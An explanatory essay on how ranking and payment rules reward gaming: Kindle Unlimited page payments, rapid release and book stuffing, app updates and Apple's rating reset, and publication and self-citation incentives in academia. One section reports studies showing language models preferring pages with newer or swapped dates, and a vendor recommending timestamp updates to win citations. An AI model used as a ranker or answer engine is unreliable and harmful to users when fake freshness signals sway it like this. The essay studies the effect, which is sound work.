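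Authors can see their own sales, so the drop they describe is probably real, but it can be explained without an age penalty. Fans on an author's mailing list buy a new book once, in its first days, and authors tend to advertise most heavily at launch. When those sales stop, a rank that favours recent sales has to fall. If authors stop advertising after a month because they have heard of the cliff, their books will fall in rank then and seem to confirm that the cliff exists.

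Amazon does document one 30-day window. According to its *Book Trends Data*, it may show shoppers how many customers have bought, read or listened to a book in the most recent 30 days. Suppose a book attracts 1,000 buyers on its first day and 20 new ones on each day after that. The count is 1,580 on day 30 but 600 on day 31, because the first-day buyers have dropped out of the window. A ten-year-old book that gained 1,000 buyers from a one-day promotion would see the same fall a month later, but to the author of the new book it would look like a penalty for being 31 days old. Amazon doesn't say that this count affects rank, so the example shows only how a sudden drop could arise without any rule about age.

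If Amazon penalises age, only a new book will help an author, but if it just favours recent activity, promoting an old one can also work. In *Kindle Unlimited Authors & The Visibility Gambit*, Gaughran, a novelist who also runs marketing campaigns for other authors, describes one such promotion, a giveaway of 30,000 copies of a standalone book that was doing poorly. Subscribers read more of it for the next five or six weeks, and two months later it still ranked much higher than before the giveaway.

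Konrath (2015), a thriller writer, reports a similar case in *kindle unlimited thoughts*. He had released no new solo novel for two years, yet in July 2015 his place in Amazon's ranking of authors improved from around 1,000 to around 400, and his daily page reads rose from 33,000 to about 85,000. He credited a change in Kindle Unlimited's rules. Both authors are describing their own successes, but their accounts are enough to show that an old book can recover after it falls.

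Some launch windows do depend on a book's age. Amazon's new-release lists exclude older books. BookBub, which emails book recommendations to readers, started a newsletter in June 2026 that accepts a title only during its first 90 days on Kindle Unlimited, according to Author Media (2026). A slot costs $350 for a thriller and $200 for a contemporary romance. An author needs about four releases a year to have an eligible book nearly all the time, a much slower pace than one a month.

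### From payment per borrow to payment per page

Amazon uses a shared fund to pay authors for what subscribers read. To receive a share, authors must enrol their e-books in a programme called KDP Select for 90 days at a time and sell them nowhere else. Authors in the programme earned $67.0 million in June 2026, according to Amazon.

At first, every borrowed book earned the same amount. Overland's *Welcome to the jungle* (2015) reports Amazon's reason for ending this: equal pay regardless of length did not align authors' interests closely enough with readers'. Under the old rule, Amazon credited the author once a subscriber had read a tenth of the book, as Overland explains. Since 1 July 2015, Amazon has paid by the page:

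payment = fund × (pages read in the author's books) / (pages read in all books)

Amazon measures books in standardised pages and pays only the first time a subscriber reads each one. It has also capped the count at 3,000 pages per reader per title, according to Amazon's *Royalties in Kindle Unlimited and Kindle Owners’ Lending Library* (2019). In 2015, Packer estimated the first rates from a fund of $11 million and 1.9 billion pages read in a month, which gives just under 0.6 cents a page. By 2018, authors were reporting a little less than half a cent a page.

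The table below shows how each rule changes the best length for a book. It uses an assumed flat fee of $1.50 per borrow and a page rate of half a cent. The author has 300 pages of new fiction and 2,700 pages of old stories. The earnings are from one subscriber who borrows everything on offer and whom Amazon counts as having finished it.

| What the author publishes | $1.50 per borrow | Half a cent per page |
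|---|---|---|
| One 300-page novel | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| The same text as ten 30-page stories | $15.00 | $1.50 |
| The novel with the 2,700 old pages added | $1.50 | $15.00 |

Under the flat fee, the best length is the shortest that subscribers will tolerate. A 30-page story also reaches the payment threshold after three pages, while the novel takes 30. Gaughran told Jeong that opportunists began publishing eight-page books on subjects such as recipes and dieting. Readers disliked borrowing a book and finding it was so short.

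Under payment by the page, dividing the novel earns nothing extra, and it loses money if readers stop between parts. One writer of historical war novels told Gaughran that 85 percent of readers went on from the first book in a series to the second. If every break lost 15 percent of the remaining readers, the ten stories would earn about 80 cents per initial reader instead of $1.50. Dividing the novel would then earn more only if ten launches attracted nearly twice as many initial readers as one. The 2015 change removed the direct payment for extra titles, but an author who believed in the launch window still had a reason to publish them.

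Under the new rule, authors earn the most by making a book as long as people will keep reading. Some novelists gained at once. Konrath made $2,892 from one novel, *Whiskey Sour*, in July 2015, according to Overland. Payment by the page also matters a great deal in romance, where many e-books sell for 99 cents. At that price, Amazon pays the author a 35 percent royalty, or about 35 cents per sale, while the author earns a dollar when a subscriber finishes a 200-page novella.

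Semuels (2018) reported in *The Authors Who Love Amazon*, published in The Atlantic, that Amazon also paid the most-read authors monthly bonuses of up to $25,000. At half a cent a page, the top bonus equaled the payment for five million pages read. Because the bonus depended on an author's total across all books, ten books with modest readerships could earn the same bonus as one popular book. Amazon now describes a bonus that it awards at its discretion to individual e-books, based on pages read and other signals. Under those terms, small readerships across many titles no longer add up toward a bonus, though each title is still another chance at one.

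### Authors who publish every month

Rapid release is the practice of publishing books in quick succession, often a month apart. The best-documented case is Alexa Riley, the pen name of Lea Robinson and Melissa King. Between 2014 and the summer of 2018 they published more than 100 romance novels and novellas, and they told Semuels that they generally released three a month. Each tried to write 3,000 words a day, working from about nine to five on weekdays only. At that rate, the two would produce about 126,000 words in a month of 21 working days, enough for three 42,000-word books.

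In a month when they released a book and made $10,000, they estimated that only $3,000 came from sales of the new title and the rest from Kindle Unlimited, mostly from people reading their older books. A new release therefore served partly to advertise their other hundred books. They had also published a 95,000-word novel with a traditional publisher. It came out nearly a year after they finished it and earned about half what they thought Amazon would have paid them.

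Other authors published less often. I.T. Lucas published 21 full-length novels in three years, about one every seven and a half weeks, and told Semuels that writing and marketing took 12 hours a day, seven days a week. Jennifer Lepp, who writes comic paranormal mysteries as Leanne Leeds, was publishing a novel every nine weeks in 2022, with some help from an AI writing tool, according to Futurism's *Authors Are Starting to Use AI to Quickly Churn Out Novels*. She allowed herself 49 days to write and edit each one. Dzieza, in *How Kindle novelists are using ChatGPT*, describes a book a month as the fast end of normal on Kindle. Samantha Christy typically wrote three romances a year, a twelfth as many as Alexa Riley, and supported a husband and four children on the income.

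This testimony from individual authors doesn't isolate the effect of release frequency on a book's rank. Fast authors differ from slow ones in genre, advertising and skill at finding readers. Reporters looking for people who make a living on Kindle will seldom meet someone who published every month for a year and gave up. So the cases show that rapid release can accompany a good income, but not how often it does, or whether the same authors would have earned less if they had published half as many books.

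Amazon (2024) marked ten years of Kindle Unlimited by publishing lists of its most-read books and authors in the United Kingdom. *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* came first in every year from 2015 to 2018, and *The Housemaid* by Freida McFadden came first in 2023 and second in the first half of 2024. The biggest readerships evidently last far longer than 30 days. But the third, fourth and fifth most-read authors of the decade, Joy Ellis, Faith Martin and Michael Anderle, have no title among the ten most-read books or in any year's top three, so they must have reached those places through the combined readership of several books. This suggests that a large catalogue helps, though an author can also build one slowly.

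### Finished books held back

Authors can use rapid release without writing any faster. When a novelist asked how to launch a three-book series under a new pen name, Gaughran suggested having the second and third books ready to follow the first at monthly intervals. The author could then take nine months to write the next three.

The supposed 30-day cliff doesn't explain why releasing books close together would work. Three books spend a total of 90 days inside a 30-day window whether they appear one month or four months apart. The gain has to come from one book helping to sell another. Someone who has just finished the first book can go straight to the second, and each launch gives the author a reason to promote the whole series. For the launch of a fourth book, Gaughran suggests making the first one free, cutting the second to 99 cents and the third to $1.99, and advertising them together.

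Holding back a finished book games a new-release list, just as holding back volumes of a finished novel to get later dates does. It does not game sales rank, because that rank is meant to track demand and the staggered sales are to real readers.

### Stuffed books

Book stuffing means adding extra material to a book to collect more page payments, as in the last row of the table. According to Jeong, the first stuffed books were crudely padded with machine translations of the same text into several languages or long stretches of junk code. Romance authors later used ghostwritten stories or their own previously published ones, in volumes of 2,000 or even 3,000 pages. An author earned almost $14 when a reader finished a 3,000-page volume.

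An author could earn both rewards with a stuffed book. The new novella gave the author a fresh launch, and the old stories behind it earned page payments again without new writing. Some authors promised readers a new story at the very end, or put a link at the front that jumped to the back, in the hope that Amazon would count every page in between. Jeong could not establish whether the links worked, and Amazon said that it recorded pages read with "high precision". Whether or not they worked, these tactics were gaming because their purpose was to raise the count of pages read without any more reading.

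Other authors paid for stuffing through the shared fund. If stuffing adds 10 percent to the pages counted, each page earns about 9 percent less unless Amazon puts in more money. An honest author with the same number of readers then earns less, and one obvious way to make up the loss is to publish more.

On 1 June 2018 Amazon began requiring books to reflect their contents accurately. Stuffers soon relabelled their books as compilations or box sets, and one, more than a thousand pages long, was among the top romance titles that month. Amazon then removed almost all the books of Chance Carter, who had founded a chat group where romance authors traded marketing tricks. By July perhaps half of Carter's inner circle had lost their place in the store, according to Gaughran in *Kindle Unlimited*. Amazon would not explain why it had removed individual authors. Some legitimate authors complained that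 it had also withheld their payments, and suspected that its fraud checks had wrongly flagged fans who rushed through a new release as fake readers.

### Readers who want the next book

*The Amazon Publishing Juggernaut* (The Atlantic, 2019) reports that romance and thriller readers tend to race through books, and that Alexa Riley published three a month to keep pace with demand. Subscribers pay nothing extra for another book, and the best-selling author Mike Omer told Semuels that Kindle Unlimited readers go through dozens a month. Someone who reads 20 a month would finish Alexa Riley's monthly output in less than five days. That reader has more than a million other titles available, but may well prefer another by an author they already like. An author who supplies it is responding to readers, even if the ranking also rewards it.

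The pace is also less extreme than it may sound. In *Lepp allots herself precisely 49 days to write and self-edit a book* (2022), a discussion on the website MetaFilter, one commenter argued that 5,000 words a day is easy for a full-time genre writer with a good outline. That rate would produce 245,000 words in 49 days, so a writer could finish a novel with weeks left for editing. The commenter also warned that many self-published authors burn out. Pesce gives the same warning and adds that income can dry up as soon as a fast author stops.

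Pesce also argues that authors who publish every month have to fall back on a formula, and that readers move on once they recognise it. Robinson and King agree that they use a formula, which consists of sexy men, headstrong women and a happy ending. But they told Semuels that readers who discovered one Alexa Riley book tended to look for more of the same, and the share of their income from old titles suggests that many did.

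## App updates and page dates that signal freshness

A Kindle author needs a new book to get a new launch, but app developers and website owners can put a new date on existing work. A ranking based only on dates treats an update that changes nothing but the date the same as a real one, and people often can't tell the two apart either.

Visitors to an app store see a date, a version number and a "What's New" note, which the developer may leave blank. In *Fresh apps*, McIlroy, Ali and Hassan (2015) compared these with what had changed inside the app. From 1 January to 16 February 2014, their software checked 10,713 free apps every day on Google Play, the main store for Android phones, and downloaded each new version. All the apps had been among the 400 most popular in their category the year before.

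The date sometimes changed while the version number and the file stayed the same. This could happen even when the update was genuine, because Google Play lets developers offer different files for different phones and shows one update date for all of them. The software identified itself as a Samsung Galaxy S3, so if a developer fixed a bug only on another phone, the software recorded a new date for an unchanged file.

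Blank notes are also weak evidence that an update changed little. Among the 100 most frequently updated apps, 45 percent of updates had a note that was blank or repeated from the previous version. The 17 apps whose developers never explained an update grew by a median of 4 percent over the period, compared with 6.6 percent for the other 83, but the difference was not statistically significant. The developers of those 17 apps were probably doing similar work without describing it.

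Comparing an app's files before and after an update often doesn't show whether the update was a token one. Added code may be only a newer version of an advertising library, which does nothing for users, and a developer who replaces 200 lines with 200 better ones may leave the file no larger. If the file is identical on every phone, the update is certainly a token one. For most other updates, someone has to use the app or read the code to tell.

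Over 47 days, 66 percent of the apps in the sample had no update, 14 percent had one at least every two weeks, and only 98 apps had one every week. Of the 100 apps with the most updates, 81 percent were still on the popularity lists a year later, compared with 45 percent of the rest. But developers of popular apps can also afford more programmers. McIlroy and colleagues also looked up the 100 by hand and the rest with software that could miss an app if its name had changed, which would exaggerate the gap.

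### A bet for resurrection

Updates attract attention, so a developer may gain from releasing one even if it makes the app worse. *Updates Management in Mobile Applications* (Comino, Manenti and Mariuzzo, 2018) models this. In its model, an app earns a lot if its perceived quality passes a threshold, and little otherwise. An update gets bloggers and users talking, but they may not like it. A shorter paper by the same economists, *To Upgrade or Not to Upgrade?*, gives an example in which an app earns 1,000 if its perceived quality is above 75 and nothing if it is below.

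| Choice | Possible perceived quality | Average quality | Chance of earning 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 100 or 60, equally likely | 80 | 1/2 |
| Update | 120 (chance 1/4), 80 (1/2) or 0 (1/4) | 70 | 3/4 |

The update lowers average quality but raises expected earnings from 500 to 750, so it is worth making if it costs less than 250. The developer can ignore the risk of a disaster, because an app rated 0 earns no less than one rated 60. Comino and colleagues call this a "bet for resurrection", by analogy with managers of failing companies who choose risky projects because they have little left to lose. For an app that is certain to stay above the threshold without the update, making it would cut expected earnings from 1,000 to 750. In the model, developers are therefore more likely to update after a bad month.

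Comino and colleagues tested the model on monthly data for the 1,000 most downloaded apps in each of five European countries, from September 2013 to February 2014. On average, developers updated an app every 13 days on Google Play and every 58 days on iTunes (the paper's name for Apple's App Store). These averages overstate the difference between typical apps. They are close to the apps' average age divided by their average number of updates, a figure that a few apps with very many updates can distort. In a given month, 54 percent of the Google Play apps and 45 percent of the iTunes apps had an update.

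On iTunes, an update raised download growth by 29.6 percent in the month of release, or by about 26 percent when the small changes over the next two months are included. A second method, which matched updated apps with similar apps that had no update, put the increase at about 15 percent. On Google Play, neither method showed a significant effect across all apps.

Comino and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between the stores. The stores may have attracted different apps and developers, or the updates themselves may have differed, because Apple reviewed each one before release while Google let developers publish at once. Among apps sold in both stores, updates raised downloads in both and the gap shrank, so part of it came from the mix of apps. On Google Play, though, updates to these apps raised downloads only if they also came out on iTunes in the same month. They conclude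 that developers released many poor updates on Google Play, where no one checked them before release.

That conclusion goes a little too far. An update released only on Google Play may fix a problem on one model of Android phone. Even a real fix like that gives few new people a reason to install the app, and the study counted only first-time installations, so a lack of new downloads is weak evidence that an update was token.

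The timing of developers' updates only partly fits the model. On iTunes, developers were more likely to release minor updates, but not major ones, after downloads had fallen. On Google Play, where developers could most easily risk a poor update, past downloads made no difference. Comino and colleagues suggest that iTunes developers held back finished updates until they needed them, which would mean that some users waited for fixes that were ready.

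During those months, every update on iTunes had to pass Apple's review and also wiped the app's displayed rating, whereas Google Play kept ratings for an app's whole life. A developer with a good rating to lose has reason to save updates for large improvements or bad months. The reset could therefore explain much of what Comino and colleagues attribute to the review.

### Apple's rating reset

From the App Store's opening in July 2008, Apple displayed only the average rating for an app's current version. After an update, the store showed "No Ratings" until five people had rated the new version. A developer with a 4.7-star rating had to choose between fixing a bug and keeping that rating. In mid-2017, Apple unexpectedly announced that it would end this rule. From 19 September 2017, developers could choose with each update whether to keep or reset their rating.

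*Platform Design and Innovation Incentives* (Leyden, 2021) used the change to measure how much the old rule had discouraged updates. It compared highly rated apps with others, because a five-star app had much to lose from a reset, while a two-star app might even gain. If the rule mattered, highly rated apps should have updated less than others before the change, and the difference should have shrunk afterwards. Counting all updates before and after would not have isolated the rule's effect, because Apple released iOS 11 on the same day, and the new operating system may have prompted updates too.

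The data cover the year before the change and the year after, for apps that spent at least a quarter of their time among the top 200 on one of their category's charts. In simplified form, Leyden's equation is

chance of an update in a given week = b × stars + c × stars × after + other terms

where "after" is 1 once the rule has ended and 0 before. The other terms include one for each app, which removes permanent differences such as a larger staff, and one for each category in each week, which removes anything that affected a whole category at once, such as iOS 11. Leyden estimated b at −0.0165, so under the old rule each extra star went with a chance of updating that was 1.65 percentage points lower. The estimate of c was 0.0107, which reduced this to 0.58 points after the change.

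The shift was immediate and lasting. It was nearly the same after Leyden excluded the summer of 2017, when developers who had heard the announcement might have delayed updates until September. It was also nearly three times as large for most apps as for the top quarter of apps by download rank, which presumably depend less on their star ratings to find customers. These results fit the view that the reset, not something else that happened that autumn, had discouraged updates.

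The size of the effect is less certain. Leyden's *platform design can stifle innovation*, a summary of the version published in 2025, reports an increase in updates of about 35 percent, from roughly one every seven weeks to one every five and a half. The working paper reached a similar 33 percent by multiplying 1.07 percentage points per star by four stars, a typical rating, and dividing by the earlier average weekly chance of an update, 12.7 percent. That calculation assumes that the rule had no effect on an app with zero stars. In Leyden's theory, the unaffected app is one whose rating attracts customers as well as no rating does. If that rating is three stars, a four-star app's weekly chance of an update rose by only 1.07 points, or about 8 percent. Across all apps, the share of weeks with an update rose from 12.7 to 13.5 percent. The rule very probably discouraged good apps from updating,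 but perhaps by much less than a third.

Fewer updates need not mean less work, since developers could have saved up small fixes and released them together. If so, small updates should have become a larger share of the total once the rule ended. Their share did rise when Leyden sorted updates by version number, but the change was not statistically significant when he sorted them by developers' release notes. Leyden takes this as a sign that some improvements were never made at all. He also reports that average ratings and the number of new ratings rose after the rule ended. Average ratings could have risen partly because developers could now keep good scores and discard bad ones, but that would not explain the increase in new ratings.

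The reset also applied equally to token updates and real ones, so a developer with two stars could erase a bad record by releasing almost anything that Apple would approve, and one with 4.7 stars lost that rating even when fixing a security hole. Leyden thinks it likely that developers of poor apps updated more often for this reason, but couldn't test it because the new rule still lets them reset their ratings. Gutt, Neumann and colleagues (2020) found in *The Fate of the App* that the effects of a reset lasted longer for apps with good reputations than for those with poor ones.

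If Apple had counted updates as a sign of quality during those nine years, it would have marked down many of its best apps. Nobody designed the rule for displaying stars to influence release schedules, but it made frequent updates a less reliable sign of a developer's care.

### Invented dates and older language models

Changing the date on a web page takes even less work than updating an app, and no reviewer has to approve it. Google has told site owners that changing only the date won't help them, but language models now also determine which pages people see, by reordering search results or selecting sources for an answer. Researchers can directly test how these models respond to dates by changing only the date on a page.

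Fang and colleagues had seven models each rank 100 passages by relevance to a query. They then added an invented publication date to every passage and had the models rank them again. The last-place passage was dated 1 January 2025, and each passage above it was dated one year earlier than the one below, back to 1926 for first place. The second ranking would match the first if dates had no effect, and reverse it if dates alone determined the order.

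Across 129 queries, individual passages moved by up to 95 places. The top ten passages became 0.8 to 4.78 years newer on average, depending on the model and query set. Larger models' rankings generally changed less than those of smaller models from the same company.

A complete reversal would have made the top ten 90 years newer, so these shifts are smaller than they may sound. The top ten also began with the ten oldest dates, so any passage that replaced one of them had to be newer, even if the model reshuffled the list for a reason other than date. Fang and colleagues compared dated passages with undated ones, not with passages that all had the same date, so they can't say how much reshuffling the extra line would have caused by itself.

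Their second experiment gave four of the models pairs of passages that human judges had found equally relevant. The passage a model preferred then got a 1980 date, and the other got a 2025 date. On average, the models switched to the newer-looking passage in 9 to 25 percent of pairs. This is better evidence of a preference for newness, because the order of the passages stayed fixed and the models had only two to compare. But the experiment didn't include the reverse test, giving the preferred passage the newer date, which would show how often models switch for reasons other than newness.

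### Tests on newer models

The models in those experiments, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old. In *What Gets Cited*, Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026) ran a cleaner test on six models, most of them newer, including GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking. Each model received two product reviews as search results, answered a question and cited its sources. The reviews differed in only one feature, the brands were fictional, and each review came first in half of the trials.

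When one review was dated 2026 and the other 2019, all six models strongly favoured the newer one. The smallest odds ratio was 14.4, which means that the model cited the newer review first about 94 percent of the time. For GPT-5.2, the ratio was above 10,000. Removing the 2019 date helped a review much less than changing it to 2026. The models favoured undated reviews over those from 2019 by odds of only 1.3 to 2.3, and 2026 reviews over undated ones by odds of 1.15 to 13. Neither result was reliable in more than three models. Dates seem to affect the models' choices most when both reviews have one.

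Because the two reviews were otherwise equivalent, the date could decide the outcome even if the model gave it little weight, so the very high odds ratio does not mean that a date outweighs quality. Choosing the newer of two equal reviews is also sensible for products whose prices change. But the test shows that a superficial update could win a page the first citation over an equally good rival. Vishwakarma and colleagues, who work at the software company Sprinklr, list "update timestamps" among their quick wins for site owners.

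*Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a page's date conflicts with its content, using old and new versions of Wikipedia pages. In one example, the older version has a hockey player at the Columbus Blue Jackets and the newer one has him at the Boston Bruins. The question asks for his team on 16 July 2025, when the newer version was already available. Each version has a true revision date and a collection date, which records only when someone fetched the copy. The researchers gave one copy a collection date of 16 July and the other 17 July, then swapped the dates.

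This swap should make no difference, but it lowered the accuracy of five models with downloadable weights by 38 to 51 percentage points. They tended to rely on whichever copy had supposedly been fetched on the day in the question, even if its contents were out of date. Telling them not to choose by collection date barely helped. The swap had only small effects on two much stronger models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

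Oh and colleagues measured models' answers, not how they ranked pages, and the weaker models favored a matching date more than the latest one. Even so, a collection date resembles a token update because it is new but doesn't show whether the contents have changed. The strongest models mostly discounted it when the text and the revision dates gave them reason to. Models had no such reason in the test with two equivalent reviews. With better models, a new date may therefore stop helping an outdated page but may still decide between two good ones.

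### Dates in live search

AI search services cite newer pages than ordinary search. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) reports that the median age of pages cited in answers about cars was 148 to 217 days, depending on the service, compared with 493 days for Google's results. These figures cover only pages whose dates the researchers could read. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) reports that a page's age mattered when Chinese-language services selected sources but was almost unrelated to where a source appeared in the answer.

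Neither comparison shows that a site would gain by changing its dates, because newer pages may also be better or easier to find. *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (2026) raises a similar problem with an earlier study of 1,100 pages, in which a recent date was among the best predictors of citation. The earlier study did not compare pages within the same site. A well-run site may keep its dates current but earn citations for other reasons, so a neglected site might gain little from changing its dates.

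The preference for newness also disappears in some settings. When choosing scientific papers to cite, models pick older ones than human authors do, according to *Citing Less Critically* (2026). The age gap was widest for citations that contrast one finding with another, at 2.8 years for GPT-5.1. Older papers have had longer to become well known, which may influence a model's choice more than their dates do.

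Making rankers ignore dates would also be unsafe. *FRESCO* (2026) uses facts that change over time to test whether a ranker can find the passage that is both relevant and current. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) reports that trustworthy dates can improve the choice of documents, but that newness alone can't show whether a document still applies.

Ranking systems could instead judge freshness from the text. The forecasting system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) must exclude news from after a cutoff date. Filtering by publication date can't guarantee this, because site owners often add new material to old pages, so a language model checks each search result and drops any that describe later events. The same approach could catch a page with a new date and old facts if something in the text indicates its age, but it would not help with a guide whose facts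 never change.

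## What counting papers and citations does to research output

Committees that judge researchers mostly count their papers and the citations those papers receive from later works. Neither count falls with age, so putting a new date on an old paper gains its author nothing. A researcher who publishes nothing for two years keeps both totals and may still gain citations to earlier papers. But each new paper raises the paper count and gives other people one more thing to cite.

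The h-index combines publication and citation counts. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, define it as the largest number h such that a researcher has h publications with at least h citations each. Someone with four papers, each with 40 citations, has an h-index of 4. If the same research were split into eight papers, with the same readership and the same 160 citations spread evenly, the h-index would be 8.

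If an author's 160 citations are spread evenly over n papers, the h-index is the smaller of n and 160/n, rounded down. Splitting the work into more papers therefore raises the h-index only until the number of papers exceeds the citations per paper. The h-index peaks at 12, with 12 or 13 papers. Sixteen papers with ten citations each give only 10, and forty papers with four each give 4, the same as four papers with forty each.

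In practice, splitting a paper will change its total citations. Readers who would have cited the whole paper may cite both halves, or they may overlook two thin papers where they would have noticed one good one. Even if the total falls, the author's h-index can rise. An author who splits four papers into eight, each with five citations, raises the index from at most 4 to 5, even if total citations drop from 160 to 40.

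The h-index limits the reward for publishing many worthless papers, since a paper that nobody cites adds nothing to it. But authors can supply the citations themselves. Smaldino and McElreath describe researchers who wrote six fake papers under an invented name, filled them with references to their own work and posted them on a university server. After Google Scholar indexed the papers, the researchers' h-indices rose dramatically.

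### Australia pays universities by the paper

Australia provides the most disputed evidence on what happens when funding depends on publication counts. In 1995, its government added publications to the formula that divided research funds among universities. The formula used the two most recent years of data, so a university had to keep publishing to keep the money. A book counted as five units and a refereed article as one, whichever journal published it. In *What happens when funding is linked to publication counts?*, Butler (2004) calculated that a unit was worth 761 Australian dollars to a university in 1996 and 3,307 in 2002.

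Butler sorted the journals in the Science Citation Index, a large database of scientific papers, into four groups by how often their papers were cited. The table shows how the share of papers from Australian universities changed in each group.

| Journals | 1981–85 to 1988–92 | 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Most cited quarter | −2% | +28% |
| Second quarter | −8% | +15% |
| Third quarter | +22% | +55% |
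| Least cited quarter | −4% | +100% |

Several checks suggest that the universities' incentives caused the increase. Staff numbers grew no faster than before, and newly created universities accounted for less than a third of the extra output. Hospitals, government agencies and the national science organisation, CSIRO, also did research but were not subject to the formula, and the trend in their output did not change at that time. Within the universities, output rose in every broad field.

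Publications determined only about half a percent of a university's operating grant, since about 5 percent of the grant was earmarked for research and roughly a tenth of that depended on publications. Central Queensland University complained that collecting and checking its publication records cost more than the records brought in. But in another paper, Butler (2003) notes that many universities passed the money on to the departments, or even the individuals, who had "earned" it. A few thousand dollars matters much more to a department than to a university. Researchers also knew that their publication lists would affect promotions and grants, so the formula may have strengthened an incentive they already had.

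It is much less clear whether the additional papers harmed quality. *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (Butler, 2003) reported that Australia had fallen from sixth to tenth place in citation impact among 11 wealthy countries, and concluded that productivity had risen while impact declined. But the fall happened between 1988 and 1993, and universities began reporting their publications only in 1993, two years before the formula rewarded them.

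van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, repeated the analysis with a longer series of data and reached the opposite conclusion. They found that Australia had increased both its share of research and the quality of that research, and that even a reconstruction of Butler's own data gave little sign of a decline. If paying for output affects quality at all, they argue, the effect is positive.

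According to Purnell (2019), in *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings*, Butler replied that universities had known about the policy changes and responded before they took effect. She also rejected the assumption that a paper in a little-cited journal must be poor research. Australian output in the leading journals had also grown, though more slowly than in other journals.

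Part of such a dispute can come from confusing averages with totals. Suppose a department publishes ten papers a year with 20 citations each, then adds five with 5 each. Its average falls from 20 to 15 while its total rises from 200 to 225, though the original papers are no worse. This doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because *Quantity versus quality in publication activity* (2023) reports that van den Besselaar and colleagues also found a rise in the average impact per paper.

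Butler has strong evidence that universities published more, but weaker evidence that the funding caused impact to fall. Anticipation of the funding could explain a year or two of the decline, but hardly one that began in 1988. The reanalysis shows that publication volume can rise greatly without a fall in average quality. It does not show that the formula improved research, since Australian science could have improved for other reasons.

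In 1999 the government proposed dropping publications from the formula, saying that counting them had probably increased volume at the expense of quality. The body representing the universities objected, and the government kept the count. A ranking signal can be hard to remove once some producers depend on it, and over half of the universities, particularly the smaller ones, were getting more than a tenth of their main research allocation through the publication count. One got over 40 percent.

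### Which papers authors add

When different kinds of publication earn the same credit, academics have good reason to choose the kind that takes the least additional work. Indonesia's 2014 promotion rules specified the level of journal academics had to publish in, but did not distinguish journal articles from conference papers, which tend to be shorter and get through review faster.

From 2008 to 2017, the number of Indonesian conference papers in the Web of Science database grew by 43.7 percent a year, compared with 2.2 percent worldwide. By 2017, conference papers made up 79 percent of Indonesia's papers in the database, compared with 22 percent worldwide. The Indonesian share was lower in two other databases, at 48 and 20 percent, but also rising. Purnell checked whether Web of Science had simply added conferences popular with Indonesians, and found that it already covered the main series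 before many Indonesian papers appeared in them.

Indonesia was also hosting more conferences. Its share of those in one large physics series rose from 3 to 20 percent in four years. Cheaper travel for local academics could therefore explain some of the growth, though organisers may have held conferences in Indonesia because academics there needed somewhere to publish. No neighbouring country had a comparable surge. Purnell considers the promotion rules the most likely cause. Later guidelines gave journal articles slightly more weight.

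Norway designed its funding model to avoid Australia's problem. The model gives more points for publishing in a select group of journals and book publishers, which produce about a fifth of each field's publications worldwide. It also divides the points among the authors' institutions, so adding names to a paper creates no extra credit. According to Schneider's *Publications or Citations*, Norway's international output rose considerably after it adopted the model, but its citation impact hardly rose.

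*Science of science* (2022), a review of citation research, cites a study which found that researchers in Norway did not shift towards little-cited journals. It attributes the contrast with Australia to the extra points Norway gives for publishing in leading outlets. *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* disputes another comparison that favoured Norway's model, arguing that the comparison's conclusions contradicted its evidence. If the quality of Australian research never fell, Norway's model did not improve on Australia's by avoiding a decline.

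Many Chinese universities went further and paid authors directly. In 2017 Quan, Chen and Shu reported on the reward policies of 100 universities, which offered between 30 and 165,000 US dollars per paper. By 2016 the average reward for a paper in *Nature* or *Science* was about 44,000 dollars. Unlike Australia's flat rate, this scale can pay more for one exceptional paper than for a career of ordinary ones. At the bottom of the scale, though, a small fee for any paper in an indexed journal simply rewards volume.

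In February 2020, China's education and science ministries told institutions to stop paying for individual papers and to rely less on paper counts. The effect of the change is hard to isolate because it covered the whole country at once and came as the pandemic was disrupting research everywhere. Researchers who no longer got a bonus could still need papers for a degree or a promotion. China's output has kept growing since, which suggests cash was not the only thing driving it.

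### Italy counts authors' citations of themselves

Italy tied academic careers to citations in a reform that began in 2010. Anyone who wants to become a professor first needs a national qualification. In the sciences, candidates had to pass two of three thresholds: the number of articles, the number of citations and the h-index. At first, each threshold was the median score of the people who already held that rank. Since the citation figures include self-citations, candidates could pass the citation and h-index thresholds by citing themselves.

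Researchers who publish often have more opportunities to cite themselves. An author who writes five papers a year, each citing four of the author's earlier ones, collects 20 citations a year even if nobody else reads the work. Doubling the output doubles both the self-citations and the paper count.

Self-citation is often legitimate, since most researchers build on their own results and have to cite them. The level of self-citation is therefore weak evidence of gaming, but a sudden increase after a rule change is stronger evidence. Seeber, Cattaneo and colleagues, in *Using citation metrics as part of academic recruitment decisions*, followed 886 Italian scientists from 2002 to 2014. Three of the four fields they studied, genetics, psychiatry and managerial engineering, used the citation thresholds. The fourth, applied economics, judged candidates by where they had published and did not count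 citations.

Self-citation rose significantly in the first three fields but not in economics. It rose most among assistant professors of managerial engineering, by 179 percent, from about half a self-citation per article to 1.3. Among full professors in the same field, who had no higher rank to qualify for, it rose 43 percent. In all three fields, self-citation rose more among scientists with relatively few citations. The increase was largest where citations were most useful to a career, but one comparison field is limited evidence because economists differ from geneticists in many ways.

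Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli (2021), in *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior*, examined more than 15,000 Italian professors. After adjusting for each professor's citable papers, number of co-authors and degree of specialisation, they found that self-citation rates had risen by an average of 9.5 percent. Behaviour varied widely, but few cases were extreme. This average is much smaller than the figures for junior staff in managerial engineering, and is a better guide to the typical professor.

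Authors can also trade citations with colleagues, which a count of self-citations would miss. Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, therefore measured what they call inwardness, the share of a country's citations that come from papers with at least one author in that country. Italy's inwardness rose by 8.3 percentage points between 2008 and 2016, about twice the average for the 11 countries they compared. In the previous eight years, it had risen by 1.8 points, only slightly more than in Germany, France and the United Kingdom. Italy's 2008–2016 rise was the largest in 23 of 27 fields.

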